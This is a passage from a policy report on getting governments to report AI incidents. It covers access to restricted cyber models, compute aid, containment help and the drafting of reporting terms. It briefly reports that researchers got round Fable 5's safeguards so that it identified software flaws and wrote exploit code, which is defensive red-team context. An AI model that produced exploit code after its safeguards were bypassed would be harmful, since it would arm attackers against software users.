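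A duty to report incidents is lighter than most of these conditions because it does not restrict what a country may build or buy. It could still become coercive if the country came to depend on the benefit. Drawing on research in Kenya, Jani (2026) argues in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that efforts to gain control over technology sometimes increase dependence. If Kenyan hospitals relied on a foreign model for their security, the supplier could influence much more than incident reports by threatening to remove it.

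Withholding a defensive tool can also harm the country that withholds it. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a collision would harm everyone. Similarly, if Kenya lost a model that finds flaws in its networks, attackers might use those networks to reach targets elsewhere. A supplier would therefore hesitate to carry out a threat to withdraw the model, and Kenya would know this. General research compute is easier to withhold because losing it would do little direct harm to other countries.

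### Access to the Mythos models in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had similar tools. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

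On 2 June the company announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. It looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favours large suppliers, which are mostly in rich countries, although many other countries use their software and would benefit from the repairs.

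Business Today, citing the Financial Times, named 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, but at least two countries are missing from the list, so Anthropic may have included one from those regions. India's government had been discussing access with American officials, and its cyber response team, CERT-In, was reportedly due to receive the model. The new partners also included ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

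On 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models. It gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5 and put Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, on general sale. Three days later, the US government issued an export control order barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

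The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had induced the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and concluded that the report revealed no special danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding this, but the US Commerce Department's own AI testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards, both old and new, were extremely strong.

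After the US order, two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost access (Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The US cyberdefence agency, CISA, had obtained full use of Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after the first partners, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). Parts of the National Security Agency then lost Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

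The US government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted" American organisations, more than 100 according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners at the government's request. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic was still working with the government to bring back Glasswing's foreign partners and gave no date.

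Access has since widened, mostly through safer channels. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background, so a user might receive suggested fixes but could not ask the model to write an attack. The company also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software. By November, defenders and life scientists could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. The product page does not say which countries qualify.

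Some countries were still getting official access to ordinary models for the first time. Until September 2026, Claude, Anthropic's general chatbot, showed users in the Democratic Republic of Congo a notice that it was unavailable in their region. The government then announced that Claude was available after an official approach to the company, but neither side explained what they had agreed. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how many Congolese had already been using it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. A supplier can therefore keep an ordinary chatbot from a country's government and large companies more easily than from its people.

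### How far governments can rely on access

The Mythos episode is good evidence that governments and companies value access to the strongest models. India negotiated for access, and the first partners were using the model on a large scale within weeks. But none of them had to accept a loss comparable to the penalty for reporting an incident. It is unknown whether India would disclose an embarrassing incident to keep CERT-In's access, and Anthropic has not shown how many attacks the repairs prevented.

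The episode is much less encouraging about promises of access. The order came ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion, and the foreign partners had done nothing to cause it. Anthropic wanted to keep serving them but could not. An American company can therefore keep a promise of access only as long as the US government allows it. Close ties with Washington did not protect foreign users either, because the order covered citizens of allied countries as well as rivals.

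The order's trigger matters even more for a reporting arrangement. Researchers found a weakness, the government learned of their report, and users everywhere lost access. Suppose Brazil's cyber response team had been given restricted access to the model and discovered that criminals were evading its safeguards. After June 2026, the team might reasonably fear that Brazil would lose access if it reported this. Access offered as a reward for reporting would then give the team a reason not to report.

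Future access may be more reliable than this episode suggests. The controls lasted 18 days, and some organisations kept the older model throughout. American officials were working out a new approach to powerful models, and may act more predictably as they gain experience. Anthropic called for a transparent legal process with clear rules. Until such a process exists, however, a cautious government would assume it could lose access at short notice.

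Chinese companies could offer lasting access to a model by publishing its weights, since neither the company nor Beijing can recall a copy that a country has already downloaded. But a government that hides an incident would also keep its copy, so this offer can't be used to enforce reporting.

### Compute programmes for developing countries

Frontier states already offer some compute and related support to poorer countries, but on a modest scale.

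| Offer | What it includes | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (2024) | Skills and wider access to AI in developing countries | $100 million |
| US programme for AI exports (ordered in July 2025) | Packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, with possible government financing | No fixed sum |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Infrastructure, AI products and services for low- and middle-income countries | No fixed sum |
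| Global fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General (February 2026) | Skills, data and affordable compute | Target of $3 billion |

None of these offers, as publicly described, depends on whether a country reports AI incidents. The American export programme helps companies sell technology, so it might lower the cost of compute for Kenya without making it free. The UN fund would rely on voluntary contributions and does not hold the amount it is targeting.

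The American pledge of $100 million, divided equally among 100 countries, would give each $1 million. At the price assumed above, that would rent about 57 chips for a year if none of it were spent on training or staff. A full $3 billion fund would give each country $30 million, enough for about 1,700 chips. The larger amount could matter a lot to a university or a shared forensic laboratory, though it is tiny compared with a leading developer's computing budget.

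Adding a reporting duty to an existing offer could backfire, because countries might feel that donors were taking back something already promised. Donors could more easily attach the duty to new funding. They could also keep basic training unconditional and reserve extra compute for countries that join the reporting arrangement.

In the Mythos episode, the closest thing to a reporting condition applied to the supplier, Anthropic. After the controls ended, Anthropic committed, as part of its work with the US government, to quickly investigate significant misuse and ways around its safeguards, and to notify "appropriate government counterparts". A similar promise to warn member countries' cyber response teams would be very useful to Kenya and would cost less than most compute grants.

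### Objections to these offers

Open-weight models make access to restricted models less valuable. If the best downloadable model is only months behind, a country can wait and get similar abilities without accepting conditions. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. But a few months matter to a defender who needs to repair software before attackers can search it for flaws with similar models. The offer would have to cover each new model as it appears, because access to a single model soon loses its advantage.

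Better open models also make compute more valuable. Kenya can download a large model for free but may not have the machines to run it. Cloud credits would let its response team study the model, test it in local languages or use it for defence. The Netherlands and India can pay for such machines themselves, so the objection is stronger in their case. The newest restricted models and early warnings from developers are probably the better offer for them.

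A more serious difficulty is that access achieves little without people who can use it. Anthropic said that by June the bottleneck in cybersecurity had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in a country's public systems in a day, and a small team can check and fix 20 a week. The team would need almost a year to fix them all, and in the meantime its list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

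Donors can pay for staff as well as model access, and can offer outputs, such as tested fixes, instead of direct access. A hospital needs fewer skills to use a tested fix than to query a model and judge its answers. Software suppliers can also make one repair for all their customers. But someone in each hospital must still install the fix, and poorer countries may have old systems that no supplier supports. Kenya might therefore gain more from five trained engineers with modest access than from unlimited access with no engineers. This is a judgement that skills are scarcer than access, and no trial has compared the two options.

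Donated compute could also help cause the kind of incident that the arrangement is meant to reveal. Dennis and colleagues list wider access to dangerous capabilities among the main risks of benefit sharing. A criminal might use a stolen account to run an altered model on machines a donor paid for.

Suppliers can limit this danger by preferring cloud or cluster time to chips, checking who uses it and keeping records. A shared cluster with good records could be easier to investigate than the commercial servers criminals can already rent. These precautions work less well when the government itself misuses the compute, for example to watch journalists. Donors could give access directly to hospitals, universities and response teams for stated purposes, but a determined government might still take control of it. In some countries, it would be safer to offer only tested fixes and other model outputs.

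### Why standing benefits suit compute and access

Compute and model access work best as standing benefits, which members receive whether or not there is an incident, because both take time to become useful. Suppliers have to vet organisations, and staff have to learn the tools. Even CISA waited about two months for full access to Mythos Preview. If Kenya's response team first received a powerful model on the day it reported an attack on hospitals, it would have to learn to use it during the emergency.

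Rewarding each report with compute could tempt some governments to exaggerate minor events or split one incident into several reports, because every government can use more compute. If members receive a standing benefit instead, additional reports don't bring them more compute. They can also use the benefit to look for incidents before they have any to report.

Access to compute and models gives a government a reason to report if it expects to lose that access when caught hiding an incident. The reason is stronger when the government is more likely to be caught. In the earlier hospital example with weak help, reporting carries a $40 million penalty and outside help is worth $15 million to the government. The next table shows how much future access would have to be worth to make reporting the better choice. It assumes that a government caught hiding an incident pays the same penalty, gets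 no help and loses all future access, while one that reports keeps its access.

| Chance that others expose a hidden incident | Value of future access needed ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 460 |
| 30% | 43 |
| 60% | 1.7 |

At a 30% chance of exposure, for example, the earlier calculation left a $13 million gap between the added cost of reporting and the value of help. For a 30% chance of losing future access to close that gap, the access must be worth about $43 million. If the government also saw a 25% chance of losing access for unrelated reasons, as the foreign Glasswing partners did, the figure would rise to about $58 million.

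A standing benefit could therefore work well for incidents involving hosted models but would do little for those involving private copies, which outsiders are much less likely to discover. No realistic amount of compute would be worth $460 million to Kenya's government, so reports of private-copy incidents would depend much more on the help a government gets after reporting.

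## Offering help with containment

Help containing an incident matters most when criminals use a private copy of a model, because a government could probably keep such an incident secret. How much outsiders can do depends on how the user accessed the model and how soon outsiders learn of the incident.

### What outsiders can do

When an incident involves a hosted model, the developer can do most of the containment remotely. To find the account, it needs identifying information such as an email address, a payment record or a few distinctive requests from a suspect's phone. It can then suspend the account, preserve the records and look for other accounts that share a payment card, device or pattern of questions. Over the following weeks, it can train the model to refuse similar requests. Users will still have the answers they have already received.

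Closing an account right away tells its users they've been noticed, and they may switch to another company or a downloaded model before police identify them. If nobody is in immediate danger, investigators might ask the company to watch the account for a few days before closing it. They should still ask it to preserve the records immediately, because a formal request to hand them over can take months.

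If the attackers are using rented servers, the cloud company should copy each machine's disk and memory before shutting it down, or the evidence may disappear. The copy could contain the altered model, the attackers' tools and a list of victims in other countries. The company can also check whether the same customer rents other machines, and it can warn its competitors, because the attackers will probably try one of them next.

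A local firm can disconnect its own copy of an open-weight model without foreign help, but it may struggle to find out what went wrong. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of discussions among 36 experts in December 2025, explains that confidentiality terms in contracts typically stop developers and the firms using their models from seeing each other's data. Nobody can then trace whether the fault came from the original model, the fine-tuning or the software around it. An outside team with access to all three might find the source, and the firm would then know whether to replace the model or repair its own software.

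If criminals are running a private copy of the model, helpers can do the most good by protecting its targets. The maker of the software under attack can fix the flaw being exploited. Security teams can share detection rules, which let other organisations' software search automatically for traces of the attack. Engineers can rebuild the victims' systems from backups. These measures work just as well against attacks that don't use AI, so a government can ask for this help before anyone has proved that a model was involved.

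If police seize a copy of a model and the country has no forensic laboratory, outside specialists can identify which model it came from and how it was altered. Helpers with access to restricted cyber models could also look for similar flaws before the attackers find them.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off, but can't switch off a copy once someone has downloaded the weights. That copy needs no authorization from the developer to run and works without an internet connection. The developer also does not find out when someone copies the file. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

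Model libraries such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous altered model from their sites, and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which slows its spread. If 50 people a day download the model, about 100 copies will be in circulation if the library removes it after two days, and about 1,000 if it takes 20. Early removal is worthwhile, but any of the first 100 people can alter the model slightly and upload it again under another name. Announcing the removal could also attract people who had never heard of the model, so a library might do better to remove it quietly.

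Containment is much more likely to succeed if the person who altered the model has never shared it. Police who seize the machine and its backups may then have every copy, though they can't be certain. A report therefore gives other countries a chance of full containment only if it arrives before anyone publishes the weights.

After a model's weights are published, governments can only prepare for its use. If it gives good advice on making a poison, for example, they can tighten controls on the ingredients and stock the antidote. Every country would need these preparations, and a public warning would let them all begin, so the reporting government might gain very little that its neighbours did not.

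### Hours, days and weeks

The timings below are estimates of how long each step should take, since they do not come from recorded AI incidents.

| Time after the report | What helpers can do | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Suspend accounts and preserve logs; copy and then stop rented machines; disconnect affected systems | Users may wipe the machines, and the attack may reach more victims |
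| Days | Search for linked accounts; remove an altered model from libraries; share detection rules and temporary protections | More people download the model, and attackers use the same method elsewhere |
| Weeks | Fix the software flaw and install the fix; analyse the altered model; strengthen safeguards; restore systems | Losses build up, but these steps remain useful for months |

Delay does the most harm while an attack is spreading. Suppose attackers have broken into one hospital and the number of affected hospitals doubles every two days. If every hospital installs a fix on day 4, engineers will have four hospitals to repair, but if the fix comes on day 10, they will have 32. Evidence is lost more abruptly, because once a customer has wiped a rented machine, help that arrives an hour later is no more useful than help that arrives a month later.

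Few organisations could keep to this timetable now. The experts in The Future Society's discussions thought many had response plans they had never tested. Staff may have forgotten their training, or the models may have changed so much that the procedures no longer apply. Emergency exercises are routine and mandatory in aviation and nuclear safety. An offer to help within hours is of little use unless the people making it have practised and know who has the authority to switch something off.

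### Governments that have asked for help

There is no well-documented case of a government with limited means calling in foreign responders to an AI incident. The closest precedents are a radiation accident and several cyberattacks.

In September 1987, two people took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, in central Brazil, thinking it might have scrap value. They broke open the capsule. The caesium inside glowed blue in the dark, and people gave pieces of it to friends and relatives. Doctors didn't suspect radiation until 28 September, about two weeks after the theft. Four people died and 249 were contaminated, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988).

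Brazil told the IAEA soon after the discovery and asked for help under a convention on nuclear assistance. Governments had adopted the convention only a year earlier, and this was its first test. *Radiation sources*, a 1988 IAEA article, reports that the agency arranged for American medical experts, its own specialists, devices for measuring people's exposure, and monitoring equipment from six countries. It also reports that Argentina, the Soviet Union, the United States and three other countries sent experts or equipment directly to Brazil.

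The prospect of this help probably did not persuade Brazil to disclose the accident. Rumours had spread through Goiânia on the night of 29 September, and by the next afternoon reporters had joined the crowd at the stadium where officials were checking people for contamination. Brazil also needed the help less than a poorer country would have. Its own teams brought the main sites under control by 3 October, and the IAEA judged that the country's nuclear institutes could do what was necessary. An earlier IAEA programme had helped make that possible by building laboratories and training staff, including a doctor who proved extremely useful.

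Brazil's experience also shows what can delay foreign help or make it less effective. Its nuclear commission later recommended easing customs rules so that equipment could enter and leave quickly, and keeping a set of instruments ready to ship. Some of the instruments it used worked poorly in heat and humidity, and digital displays were hard to read in bright sunlight. AI responders might have similar trouble if they needed legal permission to enter a network, or if their tools didn't work on a hospital's old computers. Asking for help also did not protect Brazil from economic loss, as sales of the main products of Goiás, the surrounding state, fell by a quarter after the accident.

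Costa Rica sought outside help after a criminal group called Conti broke into its Finance Ministry in April 2022, encrypted data and demanded $10 million. The technology ministry learned of the attack on 17 April from Conti's post on the dark web, although the Finance Ministry had been dealing with it for days. *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023) draws on an interview with Jorge Mora Flores, then the technology ministry's head of digital governance. One of the technology ministry's first steps was to ask contacts in Spain, the United States and Israel for advice and support.

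Spain donated 100,000 licences for ransomware-blocking software to Costa Rica and sent a technical team. Israel supplied intelligence, the United States gave technical support, and Cisco and Microsoft provided free tools. This help came quickly largely because Costa Rica already had agreements or working relationships with those who gave it. The Associated Press' *Costa Rica under assault is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks* reported that the country's cyber response team had ties with its American counterpart before the attack.

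By 8 May, officials thought they had the situation under control. But a new president took office that day, and Mora Flores believes the handover disrupted the response and gave the criminals an opening. On 31 May another group, Hive, used stolen passwords to attack the social security fund, reportedly affecting about half of its 1,500 servers. According to Zerbe's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, German, Dutch and American authorities, working with the EU police agency Europol, effectively shut Hive down in January 2023. Like joint takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), this cross-border action was useful, but it came about eight months too late to protect the fund.

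Costa Rica had spent more than $24 million on its response by June 2022, and eight months after the attack it still had not restored everything. Estimates of the trade lost through customs delays start at $38 million a day. If those estimates are right, help that ended the customs failure one day sooner would have been worth more than the government's entire response bill. Lostri and Wood conclude that the harm would have been worse without foreign help. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much worse.

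The largest payment came too late to help with containment. The United States announced $25 million for Costa Rica's cybersecurity nearly a year after the attack, following a direct request from Costa Rica's president to the US president, according to CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica*. Albania had received a grant of the same size a month earlier.

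On 15 July 2022, hackers working for Iran's government damaged Albanian government systems and disrupted public services. They had been inside the network since May 2021. Shortly after the attack, Albania brought in Microsoft's incident response team (Microsoft, 2022). The attempted destruction affected less than 10% of the systems, but this figure does not show how much damage the responders prevented.

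The United States sent a military team to Albania only after a second attack in September, which hit a system used for passport checks. The team had two dozen people and the mission lasted three months, according to The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania*. American help may have begun earlier, since a White House representative cited by Information Security Buzz said FBI ransomware specialists gave both Albania and Costa Rica initial assistance.

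Vanuatu, a small Pacific state, was slower to recognise that it was under attack. By some accounts, the attack began to affect its government network on 30 October 2022, but officials first blamed the weather. The network failed on 6 November. Australian experts were helping by 14 November, and by the end of the month the government had restored 70% of its servers.

In Goiânia, Costa Rica and Albania, the public could already see that something was wrong, or soon would have. These cases show that governments under pressure will accept and value foreign help, but not that the promise of help can lead them to disclose a hidden incident. Any government that kept quiet and coped alone would be missing from the record. The meningitis vaccine scheme remains better evidence that promising help can encourage disclosure.

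### Standing teams

A government can count on help more easily if someone has organised it in advance. For nuclear emergencies, the IAEA runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), made up of countries that have registered experts and equipment they could send. According to the IAEA's *International assistance*, the agency's emergency centre assesses each request and gives initial advice. It may then send a small fact-finding mission, which recommends whether a larger team should follow. Specialists can also advise from abroad.

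Hit 96.7's *UAE helps strengthen international nuclear emergency response* reports that forty-three countries had registered by the time the United Arab Emirates joined. Any IAEA member can ask for the UAE's help, but the UAE must approve each request. Under the underlying treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) in the Centre for International Law's edition, a country that receives a request must promptly reply whether it can help and on what terms, but it doesn't have to help. It may offer help free or ask for repayment, and it should consider the needs of developing countries when deciding which.

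On the same day, governments adopted a separate treaty on warning other countries about nuclear accidents. It has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The assistance convention does not require a country to have given such a warning before it asks for help, but asking for help reveals the accident anyway. Containment help for AI would have the same advantage, because a government would have to tell responders what was wrong, whereas it could accept compute and still keep its incidents secret.

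An AI network could also help governments that only suspect an incident. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response* recounts that after the explosion in Beirut in August 2020, Lebanon asked the agency to check whether radiation levels had risen, and it sent a team to take measurements. A government could similarly ask AI specialists whether a model had played any part in an attack.

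The EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays private companies to be available when EU members or institutions ask for help with major incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, manages the reserve, and ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) gives its budget as €36 million. ENISA can convert unused expert days into preparedness work. At an assumed €1,500 a day, the budget would buy 24,000 expert days, enough for 80 month-long deployments of a ten-person team.

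A country outside the EU faces stricter rules. It must belong to the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, under an agreement that specifically covers the Reserve. The victims must work in critical sectors, and the incident must cause significant disruption or risk spreading into the EU. The European Commission's *authorising support from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for Moldova* (2026) lists three further conditions. The country must

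- comply with the relevant terms of its agreement;
- have taken adequate steps to prepare for serious incidents; and
- be a country whose support fits the EU's foreign and security policy.

Each authorisation lasts at most a year, though the EU can renew it. Moldova qualified in July 2025 and received its first help that September, according to ENISA's *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive support*. In June 2026 the Commission proposed extending Moldova's access for another year. The EU has since added Ukraine, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine*. The Netherlands can use the Reserve because it is an EU member, but Kenya, India and Brazil have no access.

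The Reserve's method of payment is worth copying for AI. A contract for a fixed number of days keeps experts available, and governments gain nothing by inventing an emergency if they can use spare days for training. That training would also give responders the practice they now lack. An AI reserve would need cyber responders, people who can examine altered models, and named contacts at the main developers and cloud companies.

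The eligibility rules are less suitable. A requirement to have prepared adequately could exclude the countries that most need help, and a government might not trust a promise that expires every year or depends on its relations with the EU. An AI reserve could instead accept any member with a contact point reachable at all hours, and use the first days of expert time to help that country prepare.

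### When help is a strong reason to report

The offer is most persuasive when the harm is at home, outsiders can stop it and the government can't do so alone.

| Incident | Value of containment help to the government | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy helps criminals attack Kenyan hospitals | High | Responders can protect the remaining hospitals, and Kenya has few of its own |
| The same attack on Dutch hospitals | Moderate | The Netherlands has more specialists and can already use the EU Reserve |
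| A gang uses a foreign hosted model for fraud in India | High | The developer can close accounts that Indian engineers cannot reach |
| Someone in Brazil attacks hospitals in Portugal | Low | Most of the benefit goes to Portugal |
| Someone publishes a dangerous altered model | Low | Nobody can recall it, and every country needs the same defences |
| A ministry's own AI system causes the harm | Low or negative | Foreign responders might expose the officials responsible |

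These ratings are judgements, and the circumstances of a case can change them. India has many skilled engineers, but they cannot replace a developer that controls the accounts. Brazil might want help with the machine used against Portugal if it feared the same person would attack Brazilian hospitals next. After someone publishes a dangerous model, help may still be valuable to a country whose own systems are an obvious target, even though it will not contain the model itself.

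Officials who caused an incident have the least to gain from outside help, however much it would benefit the public, because they may lose their jobs or face prosecution if foreign engineers find out what happened. Reports of such incidents are therefore more likely to come from auditors, opposition politicians or staff.

The government must also believe that help will come in time. In the earlier hospital example, strong help was worth $100 million to the government and reporting cost it $40 million. If the government saw only a one-in-three chance of help arriving in time, it would value the offer at about $33 million and stay silent. To report, it would need to think the chance was at least 40%. A standing team with a record of fast responses could therefore bring in more reports than a larger but vaguer promise.

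### Fear of foreign responders

Responders may need to see a ministry's network, the citizens' data stored on it and its security weaknesses. A government has good reason to ask what else they will do with that access, especially when they work for a foreign military.

The American team in Albania was on what US Cyber Command calls a "hunt forward" operation, in which specialists look for intruders in another country's networks. The United States openly benefits from these operations. In US Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023), the unit's commander says they bring American forces closer to their adversaries' activity. An American official also told CyberScoop that aid to Costa Rica made sense partly because of Latin America's place in the competition with China. A helper's self-interest makes its offer more believable, but it also gives the host country a reason to worry.

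In *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tacita McCoy-Parkhill urges Britain to also use such missions to gather intelligence and prepare attacks on adversaries' systems. McCoy-Parkhill stresses that a country which invites defenders has not agreed to this, and proposes settling with it beforehand which data Britain could use to plan attacks, whether Britain could operate through the host's systems, and when it would tell the host. These are one author's recommendations and not British policy, but a cautious government in Nairobi or Brasília might take them as evidence that visiting teams could take on these roles.

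Existing missions have some safeguards. In Albania, the Americans worked beside local staff and searched only networks that Albania had chosen. They shared findings outside the country only with its permission. They did not remove intruders, which kept control with Albania. A country with few engineers, however, would need additional help to act on the findings.

The written terms of the nuclear assistance convention go further. The host directs the overall response on its own territory. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the agreed assistance, and helpers must not interfere in the host's domestic affairs. Either side can ask to end the mission at any time. The convention also gives helpers immunity from arrest and prosecution for acts they perform as part of their duties, unless the host opted out when it joined. A government worried about spying might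 want a narrower immunity for people who handle its data.

For AI incidents, the host could keep evidence on its own machines, let visitors examine it there and record what they do. It could exclude intelligence staff from the team and, when the visitors leave, close every account it opened for them. It could choose responders from a neighbouring country or a private company, although a company may have to answer to its own government. These measures reduce the risk but can't remove it. A country with few specialists will find it hard to supervise experts who know its systems better than it does, so it might ask a third country to send an observer.

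Outsiders can provide much of the help without access to the reporting government's networks. A developer can close accounts, a software maker can issue a fix, and security teams can send detection rules. Kenya could accept all of this on the first day and take longer to decide whether to admit a foreign team.

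## Writing terms that reward honest reports

An official who has just learned of an attack needs to know whether to report it, how soon, to whom, and what will happen to the country afterwards. If the terms leave any of this vague, a cautious official will wait. No governments appear to have signed such terms for AI, so the thresholds, deadlines and sums suggested below are based on reasoning and on practice in other fields. Negotiators would need to adjust them.

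*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. A reporting system can aim to learn from incidents or to hold someone responsible for them. Few systems do both, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. An arrangement that depends on early warnings should therefore use reports only to contain harm and prevent repeats, and leave punishment to the courts and regulators that already handle it.

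### Triggers, deadlines and content

An official should be able to check a trigger within an hour. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest replacing legal tests, such as whether an incident infringed fundamental rights, with measurable stand-ins that governments define in advance. A member state could owe a report when any one of these happens:

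- There is evidence that a model helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that a thief has taken a model's private weights, or that a developer has lost control of a model, even if no harm has followed.
- An incident with suspected AI involvement crosses two of four limits: 10% of a service's users, 24 hours of disruption, $100,000 in losses, or victims in a second country.
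- Several smaller incidents with the same apparent cause cross those limits together within 90 days.
- Complaints about a harm on the country's own list reach twice their usual level.

The first trigger comes from Gomez and colleagues, and the limits in the second adapt the EU's rules for financial firms. A percentage limit suits small countries, because a bank with 30,000 customers could never reach the EU's alternative limit of 100,000 customers. Requiring an incident to pass two limits excludes most ordinary fraud, which can easily pass the $100,000 limit.

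Officials would only need to suspect that AI was involved. The terms could define suspicion as two observable signs, such as messages arriving faster than a person could type and fluent text in several languages. Reporting near misses outside the first trigger could stay voluntary. Experts in The Future Society's discussions favoured this kind of split, with compulsory reports for severe incidents and a voluntary channel for early signs.

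Existing deadlines range from six hours in India's guidelines to 15 days in the EU. Members could extend Vietnam's two-stage approach to three stages.

| Stage | Deadline | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours | What is happening, which systems it affects, why officials suspect AI, what help they want and who may see the notice |
| Update | 72 hours | How the user reached the model, what evidence exists and which other countries are at risk |
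| Full account | 30 days | Cause, losses and response, with the seven mandatory items in the OECD framework |

"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to any question in the first notice. A government should also be able to withdraw a mistaken notice without losing anything, or it will wait to see whether the problem goes away.

The reporting clock should start when the national cyber team has grounds to think an incident meets a trigger. If it started when the attack began, a country that discovered an old attack would already be in breach and would have a reason to hide it. Officials might then delay recognizing an incident, so each notice should also give the time of the first complaint from a victim.

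### Who should receive the report

No one has compared possible recipients on real AI reports. The ratings below are judgements based on what each body does now.

| Recipient | Speed | Trust | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Hours for a hosted model, but it can do little about a private copy | It has a reputation and a market to protect | It wants secrecy too, but may have to tell its own government |
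| A frontier state's AI institute | Days, unless it keeps staff on call | Expert, but part of a government that can restrict access | Other agencies may ask for the information |
| The international network of AI institutes | Slow, since it works mainly on the science of testing | Broader than one state, though few poorer countries take part | Members would first have to agree on rules |
| A regional cyber team | Hours, if it has staff on call | Familiar to local officials, but neighbours can be rivals | Good for routine technical warnings, weaker during disputes |
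| A UN body | Slow, because many governments must agree on procedure | The widest membership | Secrets are hard to keep among 193 governments |

AI institutes have technical skill but no enforcement power. According to The Future Society, companies voluntarily let the institutes test their models, and would cooperate less if the institutes also policed them. A government might find an institute less threatening than a regulator, but the institute could not order a company to close an account.

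Reports should probably go first to a small desk staffed around the clock, which a regional cyber team could host. It would resemble the cybersecurity industry's clearing houses, which take sensitive reports from many organisations and pass on anonymised warnings. When the incident involves a hosted model, the reporting government should contact the developer at the same time. An AI institute could analyse evidence once that government agrees. A UN body could publish yearly statistics without seeing live cases.

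A single desk would miss incidents that national officials never hear about or prefer to hide, so banks, hospitals and researchers should be able to write to it directly. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of the country's collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%.

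### Chinese models, Washington and Beijing

Suppose Brazilian police seize a machine running an altered copy of GLM-5.3, a model from China's Z.ai. American specialists might be well placed to help, but a report to Washington would give American officials an argument against a Chinese company. Brazil might fear losing Chinese investment as a result. If the incident involved a hosted American model, a report to Beijing could show an American rival how to get around the model's safeguards, and Washington might then restrict Brazil's access.

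*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes how competition between the two powers puts growing pressure on poorer countries when they choose suppliers. The paper is about sharing benefits rather than incident reporting, and there seems to be no documented case of a government withholding an AI warning because of this pressure.

Brazil could not avoid the problem by telling only the developer, because any developer might tell its home government. Wei and Heim note that a Chinese regulation from August 2023 requires companies offering generative AI to report illegal content to the government. Anthropic has promised to notify government counterparts about significant misuse.

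A neutral desk could send the attack method and the recommended defences to Washington, Beijing and every member at the same time. It would give the model's name and digital fingerprint only to the developer and to cloud companies that can search for copies. For an open-weight model, withholding the name from others would slow the response very little, because the developer cannot switch off private copies anyway. After 30 days, or sooner if lives depended on it, the desk would release the name to everyone.

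The two frontier states might refuse to pay for a desk that withholds information from them. But they would still receive warnings from it that they would otherwise never see, which is the best argument for offering them this version first.

### What a report must not cost

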